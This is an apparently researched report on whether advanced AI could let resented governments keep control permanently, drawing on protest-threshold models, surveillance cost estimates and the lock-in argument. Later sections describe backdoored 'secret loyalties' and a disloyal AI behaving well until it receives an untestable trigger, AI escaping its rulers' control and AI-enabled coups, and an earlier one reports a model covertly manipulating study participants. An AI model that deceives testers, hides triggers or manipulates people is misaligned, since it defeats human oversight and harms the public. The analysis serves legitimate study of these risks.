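# Whether Advanced AI Could Make Social Control Durable Despite Public Resentment

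## What social control is and how it can fail

Social control is the means by which rulers get a population to comply, whether through force, surveillance, information or reward. All governments practise some of it. Those that rely mainly on force and deception have often looked secure until shortly before they fell. They fell partly because their people resented them and partly because their own soldiers and police stopped obeying. Computers can already pick a face out of a crowd and hold a persuasive conversation, and machines may take over some of the work of soldiers and police. Advanced AI might therefore remove both weaknesses. If it does, a government that most people resent might be able to stay in power indefinitely.

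A government's control is durable if it survives the shocks that have usually brought down earlier governments of its kind, such as mass protest, a leader's death or a split among its leaders. This report uses that standard because no one can observe whether control lasts indefinitely. A government can meet it even if the public hates the government.

### Coercion, persuasion, manipulation and surveillance

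Coercion means getting people to comply by punishing them or threatening to. The standard example is a robber who says "your money or your life". Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, which acts directly on a body (a shove, a prison cell), from volitional coercion, which arranges a person's situation so that they must obey to avoid harm. No state has enough prison cells for everyone, so controlling a whole population depends mostly on threats. A threat works only on people who believe someone will carry it out, and that someone has nearly always been a human who could refuse.

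Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. For example, a friend might talk someone out of buying a used car by showing them its repair bills. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls this rational persuasion, in which the speaker is open about the goal, offers facts and reasons, and leaves the listener free to weigh them.

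Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. For example, a mother who wants her son home for the holidays might guilt-trip him by sighing about how few she has left. People dispute where manipulation begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. But guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, and people still call them manipulation. Whether people notice the influence matters to a ruler, because they have no reason to resent what they don't detect but plenty of reason to resent a propaganda broadcast they all see through.

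Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation, which is always present because manipulation subverts the target's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the change is bad for the person. Someone could therefore resent a government's manipulation even if the government's advice was sound.

In *Surveillance*, the sociologist David Lyon (2022) gives the usual definition of surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes that include influence and protection. A supermarket loyalty card is a mild example, since the shop records what each customer buys and uses that record to target its offers. Lyon describes a long shift from watching bodies to sorting people into categories by the data about them. Surveillance alone doesn't force anyone to do anything, but it helps those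 who coerce or persuade decide whom to target. People who suspect they are being watched may also keep quiet without being told to.

All four can cause resentment, which is hostility to being controlled or manipulated, whether or not people show it. Backlash is resentment turned into action that hinders the controller, such as a protest, a refusal or a new legal limit. An office worker who hates her employer's tracking software but keeps working under it feels resentment. If she and forty colleagues refuse to install it, the employer faces a backlash. A government can withstand much resentment for a long time, so a survey in which people say they hate surveillance does not show that surveillance will fail.

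### From resentment to collapse

For resentment to end a government, four things have to happen:

1. People are privately hostile to the government.
2. They learn that many others are hostile too.
3. They act together.
4. The enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police, officials and informants whose obedience the government needs, refuse to stop them.

The fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania in December 1989 went through all four in a few days. The political scientist Milan Svolik recounts it in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. Nearly a decade of austerity had left Romanians short of essential goods, and riots broke out in the town of Timișoara. Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn the rioters, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him and demanded that he step down. Everyone in the square could now see what the others thought. When promising higher salaries did not help,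 he ordered the security forces to clear the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial.

People under a harsh government hide their views and may praise in public what they detest in private, a habit that the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification. As a result, each person sees a country full of apparent loyalists. Kuran argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that a government that looks unshakeable for this reason can collapse after a slight rise in visible opposition, because the rise shows people how many others agree with them. Formal models of this process give each person a protest threshold, the share of others who must already be protesting before that person joins.

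In Iran in January 2026, hostility, shared knowledge and joint action were all present, but they did not bring down the government. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts that street cameras that detected women without the compulsory hijab had failed to stop the disobedience, and that millions of people then came out across all 31 provinces. The government survived because armed enforcers, some of them from foreign militias, fired on the crowds. The death toll may have passed thirty thousand. On this evidence, the cameras contributed little to the government's survival.

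Backlash can also win concessions from a government that stays in control. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the country's covid lockdowns, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper. In early December the government dropped most of the restrictions, but it also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

Public resentment can bring down a government only if every step in the chain happens, so the government has to block only one. But the steps affect one another. Soldiers have private opinions and families, and in Romania the army stopped shooting only after the protests had spread. A ruler who keeps crowds small may never have to test whether the troops would fire on a large one.

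### Endings that need no public

Many rulers lose power without a popular uprising. Svolik examined every authoritarian leader who left office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections and regular successions. He could establish how 303 of them left. Insiders removed 205, more than two-thirds. Svolik counts all of these removals as coups, whether or not the army took part. Popular uprisings removed 32 leaders, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16.

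These figures are about leaders, but the question here is about systems of control, which can outlast a leader. When Leonid Brezhnev pushed out Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Soviet Communist Party went on ruling as before. The public can also play a part in a coup, since protest may frighten insiders into moving against a ruler. Elite defection, when enforcers or senior insiders stop supporting the ruler, can be the last step in the chain or happen without the earlier steps.

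Succession is a separate danger. Hafez al-Asad of Syria spent his last years eliminating potential challengers to his son, which suggests he had little confidence that the succession would hold after he died. Some dictators, such as Saddam Hussein and Stalin, become too strong for their own inner circle to remove, but a foreign army overthrew Saddam and Stalin died of a stroke. AI that kept every citizen quiet would have prevented neither. A ruler could guard against coups by using surveillance on his own generals, but surveillance offers no obvious help against a stronger foreign army.

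### Where AI would act on the chain

AI persuasion would act on the first link, private opinion. If it worked well enough, people would sincerely approve of the government and there would be no hostility to suppress. Tools that act on later links leave the hostility in place and block its effects, so a government that depends on them has to keep using them.

Censorship acts on the second link by keeping people from learning what others think. Software can remove posts far faster than human censors can read them, but it still leaves gaps. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that a post in China can spread widely before the censors reach it, and that readers can infer from its disappearance that something happened.

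Surveillance acts mainly on the third link, joint action, because organisers have to find one another and meet. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how this works in Moscow, where the metro has a face-recognition system called Sfera. Residents who had joined past protests reported that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before any planned protest had taken place. AI could also weaken joint action economically, because a strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues that if AI replaces human labour, wealth will concentrate in few hands and civil society will be less able to resist.

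Automation would act on the fourth link. Svolik observes that dictators rarely have enough resources to rule alone and so depend on allies, including the generals in charge of repression. A machine that did the generals' work would reduce that dependence, and an autonomous weapon would not refuse to fire because it had relatives in the crowd. Automation could matter even without replacing every soldier. Human analysts still approved the targets recommended by Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza, but Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that the analysts spent only about 20 seconds checking that a target was male. Lavender was a wartime system, not one for governing a population at home, but it shows how people can remain part of a procedure while exercising very little of the judgement that makes refusal possible.

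Most policing has not gone even that far. Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing". A camera can identify a protester, but someone still has to make the arrest, and that person can shirk, disobey or change sides.

A controller in late 2026 can already use several of the abilities these links require. Software can read and sort more messages than any human staff could, and *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes systems that analyse text, sound and images together in real time. Police routinely use face recognition, including in democracies. Thirteen British police forces run vans that scan passers-by, Sania and colleagues report, and by 2022 Moscow's system, which the city had introduced for paying fares, had led to the detention of 141 people for protesting. Language models can also change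 minds in conversation. In nine experiments that Akbulut and colleagues ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, working towards a hidden goal, shifted both what participants believed and what they did, though the results differed by topic and country. Chats with paid volunteers are very different from years of state propaganda, and the measured shifts may owe as much to fair argument as to manipulation. Models can also act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks with many steps instead of only answering questions. Such an agent could in principle compile a file on a suspect from scattered records, a job that once took an officer days.

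### The main positions

Those who expect lasting, or even permanent, control think that AI could cover every link at once. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists the necessary tools in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (reported in Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, they are swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, years of personalised propaganda and AI that advises on strategy. The Decoder adds that his main concern about the weapons and the strategic systems is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

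Some expect errors and backlash to limit control. Anastasopoulos and Lian, for example, argue that any system that predicts dissent must either punish many harmless people or miss real opponents. They call this trade-off the calibration dilemma and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

Others, including Carrozza and colleagues, think the answer depends on the country. China built its digital controls on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, and protest there has continued. In their view, AI makes a larger difference to governments that are still becoming authoritarian and can now buy surveillance systems they could never have built.

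## Models of why resented governments survive and then fall suddenly

Social scientists have built formal models to explain how a government that most people resent can last for decades and then fall within days. These models reduce the situation to a few quantities, such as the risk of protesting or the number of people already in the street, and show how people would behave if nothing else mattered. Researchers can then ask which of these quantities AI would raise or lower.

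### Kuran's model of hidden opposition

*Sparks and prairie fires* presents Timur Kuran's model, in which people choose a side in public by weighing reputation against integrity. Each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow with the size of the side. But pretending to support a side one detests is unpleasant, and the more one detests it, the worse it feels. While the opposition is tiny, even people who hate the government do better by praising it. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes more attractive, and each person switches when it reaches a certain size, called their protest threshold. Those who hate the government most switch first, because they find pretending most unpleasant.

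People in the model decide whether to protest by weighing their personal gains and losses, because one person among millions can't determine whether the government falls. Misery alone therefore doesn't start a revolt, since a hungry man who expects to protest alone stays at home, however much he blames the government.

The sociologist Granovetter (1978) had earlier used thresholds to explain riots. In his account, an instigator will riot even if nobody else does (a threshold of zero), while a respectable citizen with much to lose might join only once 80 or 90 per cent of the group has.

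*Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran's article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, gives an example of ten people whose thresholds for joining a protest are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent of the group. The first person protests whatever the others do, which puts 10 per cent of the group in the street. The next two would join only if they saw 20 per cent protesting, so they stay at home, and so does everyone else.

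Now suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 20 has a bad encounter with an official, and her threshold falls to 10. She joins the first protester, so 20 per cent of the group is now protesting. That is enough for the other person with a threshold of 20 to join, which raises the share to 30 per cent, and the fourth person then joins too. The crowd keeps growing until nine people are protesting, and only the person with a threshold of 100 stays away.

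If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same change of heart would have brought out only two people. Nobody could have told the two groups apart beforehand, because each had one protester and nine apparent loyalists. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even those with the most to lose. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would put down the revolt.

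Censorship can stop the revolt without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose that, in the case where nine of the ten people protested, censors hide half of every crowd. One person still protests, but the others see only 5 per cent of the group protesting instead of 10. The woman whose threshold is 10 per cent therefore stays at home, and nobody else joins.

This kind of control could last for years because no one has a reason to act differently, but it is brittle. If the censors fail for a day, the woman sees the protest at its true size and joins the lone protester, and the crowd grows to nine. In the original group, where two people had thresholds of 20, the protest would not grow even if the censors stopped working.

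Hiding a protest also gets harder as it grows. *The Arab Spring* (2012), which applies a mathematical model to Egypt's revolution, finds that a government can suppress a protest by hiding it only while the protest is still small. In the simulation of Egypt, the government fails because it doesn't reduce the protest's visibility enough.

Loosening control can endanger a government for the same reason that failing to censor can. Punishing dissent less also lowers people's thresholds for joining the opposition. Before the Iranian revolution, the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, partly to head off American pressure over human rights. Iranians welcomed these changes, and Kuran thinks they helped the opposition grow by letting people see how many others disliked the Shah.

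AI could change three quantities in this model. Faster censorship would lower the share of a protest that other people see. Surveillance would raise thresholds, since each protester would face a greater risk of arrest. Persuasion would reduce private hostility, and only persuasion would make control less prone to sudden collapse.

Surveillance has a weakness because people's thresholds depend on how good they believe the cameras are. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe governments that exaggerate their AI as running a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. If a conspicuous failure exposes the bluff, many thresholds fall at once. In Kuran's original group, where the protest stopped at one person, lowering everyone else's threshold by ten points would lead all ten people to protest.

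The 1989 model treats private opinions as fixed while people decide what to say, but those opinions may change over longer periods. Kuran argues in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that when people hide their views, public debate becomes poorer and private opinion changes as a result. People who never hear a criticism may stop thinking of it. Long silence could therefore reduce some of the hostility that makes a government vulnerable to sudden collapse, and AI censorship that suppressed all criticism would speed this up.

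The model also has no separate category for enforcers. A soldier is a citizen whose public stance carries extra weight, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. The opposition takes over once its weighted share passes one half. In February 1917 the regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and the recruits who had replaced them in Petrograd fell apart when they met the crowds. Autonomous weapons would carry weight but have no private opinion. If they carried more than half of the total weight, no change in human opinion could push the opposition past one half.

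### Protest as information

In Kuran's model, people join protests because larger crowds make joining safer and more rewarding. Political scientist Susanne Lohmann offered another reason in her study of the weekly demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, in 1989. People are unsure how bad the government is and how many others oppose it, so they treat turnout as evidence of both.

A protest's effect depends on how its turnout compares with what people expected. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of research on how people learn from one another's actions, explains that in Lohmann's analysis a small protest can grow explosively if it is larger than expected, while a large protest that falls modestly short of expectations can make the movement collapse. For example, if everyone expects 500 marchers and 5,000 come, opponents of the government learn that more people share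 their view than they thought. If everyone expects 100,000 and 80,000 come, they learn that fewer people do, even though the crowd is sixteen times larger.

Surveillance would make marching riskier and so reduce turnout, but it would also make each marcher stronger evidence of public anger. If people know that cameras will identify everyone in the square, they can infer that those who came anyway are very angry. A ruler might do better to make turnout hard to judge. AI could produce convincing footage of empty squares, or so much fake footage of crowds that people stop believing any of it, though this would work less well on people who can see the square themselves.

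In Lohmann's account, a government falls once protest has shown enough people how bad it is. That fits Leipzig, but the crowds in Iran in January 2026 left little doubt about what millions of people thought, and the government survived by shooting at the protesters.

### The dictator's dilemma

In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma, in which the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they really think, and the less secure he becomes. In Kuran's example, the ruler can't see the thresholds any better than the ten citizens can.

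Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned Wintrobe's claim into a formal model. When repression is harsh, neither the ruler nor his opponents know how popular he is. He may call out the security forces against a threat that doesn't exist, or hold back and lose power. The published version (2025) adds that partly competitive elections can ease the problem by revealing some discontent in a controlled way, but they may also lead to more repression, because a better-informed ruler can risk more of it. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in a survey of authoritarian institutions, also list gathering information among the reasons dictators hold elections, along with disciplining officials and projecting strength.

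Censorship creates a similar trade-off, since the government can't learn from posts that it stops people from publishing. In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* by Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2021), the government censors less than it otherwise would so that it stays informed.

In an early version of the model, however, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) found that the dilemma disappears if the ruler can adjust punishments to produce any level of self-censorship he likes. For example, a government that jailed organisers but ignored complaints might prevent protests and still learn what people are unhappy about. AI that could distinguish organising from complaining in millions of messages would make such adjustment easier.

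AI would change how much rulers can learn at a given level of fear, but it is disputed whether they would learn more or less. People who lie to a pollster still search, shop, travel and write to friends, and software could infer their opinions from records of this activity. But *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a paper on a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which frightened citizens also watch what they do online, so the more a government represses, the less useful information its AI has to learn from and the worse the AI performs. How serious this is depends on how much people can hide, and it is easier to avoid posting about politics than to avoid carrying a phone.

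Officials distort the data too. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials have reasons to hide unrest when their superiors want stability, and to exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Replacing human analysts with AI doesn't solve this, because the data still comes from officials who fear the ruler. Software trained on their reports can make bad numbers look authoritative.

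Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, describe a related loop within the ruler's own circle. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and they are less able to keep him from disastrous decisions. Capable AI advisers could weaken this loop by giving him competent advice without creating a potential rival, but only if he listened to the advice.

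### Models of manipulation

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman wanted to explain why many recent dictators have killed far fewer people than earlier ones. They call these rulers informational autocrats because such rulers survive mainly by convincing the public that they govern well.

In their model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and only he and an informed elite know which. Everyone else judges from state media, independent media and their own standard of living. An incompetent ruler can pay for propaganda, censor the independent media or buy the elite's silence. He tries to avoid open violence because it would damage his image. Their examples include Alberto Fujimori's Peru, Hugo Chávez's Venezuela and Vladimir Putin's Russia, though Russia has since turned to much more open repression.

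In this model, manipulation limits itself because the ruler pays for propaganda and bribes from the same budget he uses to raise living standards, and people notice when they get poorer. They also know that an incompetent ruler has reason to lie, so they discount good news. AI would make propaganda and censorship cheaper and leave more money for everything else, though it could not easily persuade people that their wages had risen when they had not. But if AI made the economy grow quickly, an incompetent ruler might look competent without much propaganda. The model is mainly about beliefs, so it applies poorly to a ruler who no longer cares what people think of him because machines do his policing.

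Scott Gehlbach and Konstantin Sonin identify a different limit in their model of government control of the media. Following the news takes time, so people do it only if they learn something useful, and a station that praises everything the government does loses its audience.

For example, suppose that half of the government's policies are good, and state television reports all of the good policies and half of the bad ones as good. Three-quarters of all policies then get a good report, and two-thirds of those deserve it. A viewer who hears good news can raise her estimate that a policy is good from one in two to two in three, so the news is useful to her. If television praised every policy, good news would leave her estimate at one in two, and she might as well watch something else.

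This limit depends on people knowing how biased a source is and being free to leave it. AI could weaken both conditions. People who use a chatbot for recipes and homework would have a reason to keep using it even if it slanted its answers about politics. A slant in only a few answers would also be hard to detect. In the model, a ruler could then use more bias before the audience leaves.

Gitmez and Sonin (2023) find that propaganda has more effect when opponents face harsher punishment, and that rulers then use more of it. Suppose that half of a government's policies are good, and that a viewer supports the government only if she thinks the chance that its policy is good is at least two in three. The government can then use television to pass off half of its bad policies as good without losing her support. If fear of punishment lowers her requirement to three in five, it can pass off two-thirds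 of them. Surveillance that made punishment more certain could therefore make propaganda more effective, even if the propaganda itself had not improved.

They also find that when citizens choose which sources to receive information from, a dictator gains nothing by tailoring propaganda to each person rather than sending everyone the same public message. This counts against a common fear about AI. The result might not hold for messages that people receive without choosing to, or that come from a source they chose for other reasons.

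Opponents can use propaganda too. In *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), the government and an opposition leader both spend resources to influence what citizens believe about the government's strength, and citizens then decide whether to attack it. AI could make this easier for both sides. The government would gain most if it could keep the opposition from using the same tools.

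### Stopping opponents before they organise

A ruler who can arrest organisers early has less need to persuade anyone. Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu (2021) model this as preventive repression, which aims to stop opponents from mobilising. In their model, the government decides how much of it to use, and its opponents decide whether to mobilise. Digital technology makes prevention more likely to succeed, so the government uses more of it, commits more abuses and becomes more likely to stay in power.

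AI would raise the success rate further. Sania and colleagues note that AI greatly reduces the labour that mass surveillance requires, so it would also lower the cost. But the model treats the government as a single actor, which leaves out the possibility that a police chief refuses an order. Prevention also has to target the right people, because false alarms create new grievances.

Preventive arrests are more useful to a ruler if the public never hears of them. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) models a government that faces organised activists and can make concessions, repress them openly, or repress them and try to hide it. Hidden repression comes to light with some probability, and citizens know this, so they don't take an absence of news as proof that nothing happened. AI could lower or raise that probability. It could delete posts about a missing student within seconds, but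 it could also help families compare cases and see a pattern.

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model surveillance in more detail. Each person wants to express some amount of dissent between 0 and 1, and has a degree of boldness, which measures how much they mind holding back. The authority decides how much dissent to tolerate, how harshly to punish anything beyond that and how closely to watch. Loud dissent is easier to notice than quiet dissent. If the level of surveillance is *v*, also between 0 and 1, the chance that the authority observes dissent of size *a* is:

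*v* + (1 − *v*) × *a*

For example, a woman might want to express dissent of 0.5 and have a boldness of 4, which makes speaking her mind worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 to her. The authority tolerates no dissent and punishes all offences equally. Without surveillance, it notices her half the time, so it has to threaten a punishment greater than 4 to silence her. With perfect surveillance, it always notices her, so it can silence her with a milder threat, as long as the punishment is greater than 2.

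Daymude and colleagues prove that for any population there is a policy that silences everyone. Under this policy, the authority tolerates no dissent, detects all of it, and threatens a punishment harsh enough to deter even the most determined dissenter. Everyone obeys, so the authority never has to punish anybody, even though people resent it as much as before.

A real government doesn't know how bold its people are and may not be able to impose such a policy overnight. Daymude and colleagues therefore also simulated an authority that starts with moderate policies, makes small random changes and keeps those that reduce its costs. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority at first tolerated more and more dissent, because punishing nearly everyone would have cost too much. It then lowered its tolerance a little at a time while increasing surveillance and punishment, and most people dissented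 slightly less at each step to avoid being punished. By round 5,000 it had suppressed almost all dissent.

When people were bold enough and wanted a moderate amount of dissent, the authority almost never reached full suppression and instead ended up tolerating nearly all dissent. Resistance was most valuable early, while the authority still had too many people to punish. Once most had fallen silent, it could punish the rest severely.

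The model counts the burden of punishment on the authority but not the burden of surveillance. This assumption was unrealistic when surveillance required paid informants, but AI is making it more realistic. Other assumptions favour the authority in ways that AI may not change. Everyone believes the authority will carry out its threats, though in practice whether it can do so depends on its enforcers. People can't plan together. Their boldness and desire to dissent stay fixed however harshly the authority treats them, so repression never makes anyone angrier. In preliminary simulations, Daymude and colleagues let people influence one another, but a small minority of bold dissidents still failed to set off a wider revolt.

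Gomes (2026), in *AI-tocracy dynamics*, also models the economy, with an autocratic government that invests in digital surveillance. In the numerical results, a deeply autocratic government can coexist with rapid progress in AI if the surveillance works well. If the government is bad at extracting data, deeper autocracy goes with declining AI technology, lower output and lower welfare. Gomes takes the effectiveness of surveillance as given, so the model can't be used to judge which of these futures is more likely.

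### Whether collapse must come eventually

Kuran predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise people, but he doesn't predict that every resented government will have one. His model also doesn't imply that every such government is one small shock away from collapse.

*Sparks and prairie fires* includes a case in which no rumour or sudden burst of optimism can start a revolution. Even if people came to expect that 70 per cent would side with the opposition, only 20 per cent would do so. Expectations would then fall, and support for the opposition would shrink to nothing. Some people in this society dislike the government, but too few dislike it strongly enough. A change in opinions or in the rewards for loyalty could make revolution possible later, but the model does not guarantee such a change.

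Other models reach similar conclusions. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, studies rebels who use violence to convince the public that anti-government feeling is widespread. His model allows two stable outcomes under the same conditions, one in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly won't. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to test Kuran's explanation of why such cascades are possible but rare.

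In practice, it is hard to tell which kind of government one is looking at. Kuran cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who wrote in 1987 that very inefficient governments, such as those of Albania and North Korea, tend to survive indefinitely as long as their elites stay united. Albania's communists lost power in 1992, while North Korea's government is still in place.

A simpler argument for eventual collapse needs no theory of protest. If a government has the same chance of falling every year, however small, it will eventually fall. At 2 per cent a year, it has an 87 per cent chance of falling within a century, but at 0.1 per cent, it has only about a 10 per cent chance, and the average wait is a thousand years. If the yearly chance kept shrinking quickly enough, the government might never fall.

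None of these models gives the yearly chance that a government will fall. Most treat the government as a single actor facing its public, so they leave out coups, contested successions and foreign armies. This is a large omission because insiders removed most of the rulers in Svolik's count.

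## The argument that advanced AI could make control permanent

Anyone who thinks AI could make control permanent has to explain how a government would survive coups, successions and foreign armies as well as protest. The argument is that AI could produce a lock-in, a state of affairs that has become extremely unlikely to change for a very long time. It has four premises:

1. AI can watch everyone cheaply.
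2. AI can replace the enforcers whose refusal has ended governments.
3. AI can carry a ruler's aims past his death.
4. No outside rival remains to defeat the system or discredit it.

According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, totalitarian states have typically fallen because of war, resistance or failed successions. The argument for permanent control is that advanced AI could remove all three threats.

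The economist Bryan Caplan developed the parts of the argument about succession and rivals in his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008). *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) added the role of AI. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Current AI falls short of that, especially in physical work, so the paper's argument concerns what a future government could do.

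### Watching everyone

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how much labour it took to watch a population by hand. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million, or about one in every 60 people.

Suppose a government today wanted a language model to read everything that 16.4 million people write, along with transcripts of their phone calls. If each person produced 7,500 words a day, or about 10,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), the population would produce about 60 trillion tokens a year. If a small model cost 20 cents per million tokens, including the notes it writes on what it finds, reading them all would cost $12 million a year, or 73 cents per person. A model 50 times as expensive would cost $600 million. The Stasi's full-time staff would cost $3.6 billion a year if each earned $40,000 at today's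 wages, not counting any pay for informants.

Giving every citizen a personal watcher would cost far more. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Renting them around the clock would have cost $87,600 a year for each citizen, and there were only enough chips for a few million watchers. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A decade at those rates would bring the annual cost to between $14,600 and about $290.

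The comparison with the Stasi overstates how much of its work the software could do. Stasi officers also interrogated prisoners and spied abroad, and informants joined opposition groups and broke them up from inside. Informants could report conversations at the kitchen table, which a model can't analyze without a microphone in the room. The estimate also leaves out the cost of intercepting the messages. If the model flagged one person in a thousand each day, someone would have to investigate 16,400 new people daily, many of them harmless.

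Almost any government can now afford to read its population's messages. It is less clear how much this helps a government keep control. East Germany collapsed even though the Stasi had files on millions of people.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Even a ruler who can identify all his opponents needs someone to arrest them. Dario Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because there are things many people won't do to others even under orders. He warns that an autocracy that used AI to carry out its orders would not face this limit. Business Today, in *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million drone army* (2026), reports his more specific warning that a single leader could in theory command 10 million autonomous drones. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's passage on the limits of today's autocracies in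 *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long and partly critical commentary.

The idea predates today's language models. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, pointed out that a ruler who relies on police and militias has to keep paying them. If he could link autonomous weapons to systems that track people's movements and social media, he could stop paying them, so he would have a strong incentive to acquire the technology.

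Finnveden and colleagues describe two ways that rebellions inside a state succeed. The army or security forces may launch the rebellion or stand aside when they could have stopped it, or rebels may win even though the government's supporters resist throughout. If loyal AI did all the work that the government depended on, the government would have no human supporters who could change sides. Rebels would then have to win by force, which would be implausible if the government were much more powerful than the population.

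They apply the same reasoning to civilian work. In their scenario, AI also produces the government's energy and goods, so people can't seriously harm the government by inaction. Engineers who run a power station can cut off the capital's electricity by staying at home, but if AI ran the station, they would have to attack it. Resentful people have often hurt governments by withholding something. Soldiers have refused to shoot, miners have stopped digging and clerks have lost files. Many people can do this at fairly low risk to each, whereas attacking a power station is much more dangerous and much easier for surveillance to catch.

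This makes automated enforcement the most important premise. Without it, police may ignore the lists that surveillance produces, a ruler who never aged could still be betrayed by his guards, and a world government with no foreign enemies could still be overthrown by its own generals. A ruler with only automated enforcement could still die or lose a war, but the people who hated him could no longer bring him down by refusing to cooperate.

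Finnveden and colleagues think that a government made dominant by advanced AI would have little reason to suppress ideas, because the population couldn't threaten it. It would mainly have to stop people from acquiring dangerous weapons or escaping its reach. People could say openly that they detested the government, publish a poll proving it and hold mass protests every week. Earlier dictatorships could not have risked this, because their soldiers would have learned that they were on the unpopular side.

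### Whether the machines would obey

Automated enforcement works for a ruler only if the AI does what he wants. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that people know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another. But they argue that a ruler would need to solve only a relatively easy version of the problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough. If he were already dominant, he could ban competing systems, so it wouldn't matter if his own were slow and expensive to check. The AI's aims would also only have to be close to his.

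A ruler could test AI systems in ways that no one can test a soldier. His staff could copy a system and run the copies through thousands of simulated situations, such as being ordered to fire on a crowd or offered a bribe by a plotter. They might also be able to read the system's internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

A disloyal system could still pass by behaving well until it received a signal that the testers couldn't produce, such as the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them may be practically impossible, so the testers couldn't include them in a test. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it meets an input of this kind, and searching its computations for any disloyal plan. They think this would probably work given enough time and money, but they do not claim that anyone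 has done it.

If a ruler failed to keep AI systems obedient, the public would not necessarily benefit, because the systems might not obey the public either. Finnveden and colleagues expect that this failure would more likely lead to rule by AI systems that nobody controls than to a return to ordinary politics.

The problem is especially serious for someone still trying to take power. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country without the broad support that coups have usually needed. A comment on the paper's page on the LessWrong forum points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power, and couldn't easily use humans to control it at the same time. Anyone qualified to inspect the machines could also expose the plot.

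### Who controls the machines

A ruler with obedient AI still depends on the people who build and operate it. Engineers update it, officers hold the access codes, and a company may have trained it. Any of them could turn on the ruler. Davidson and his co-authors warn of secret loyalties, where someone trains a system to appear to serve its official owner but to serve another person at a critical moment.

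Insiders removed more than two-thirds of the leaders in Svolik's count, and automation could make such removals easier. A general who plans a coup today has to recruit other officers and hope that none of them reveals the plot, but one with the codes to an automated army might not have to recruit anyone.

The ruler could divide the codes among several people so that none could use the army alone. But each could then block his orders, which automation was supposed to prevent. He could instead have AI systems supervise one another. Finnveden and colleagues describe hierarchies in which more reliable systems, with less exposure to new experiences, check those that have been at work longer. This involves fewer people but makes him more dependent on the AI being loyal from the start.

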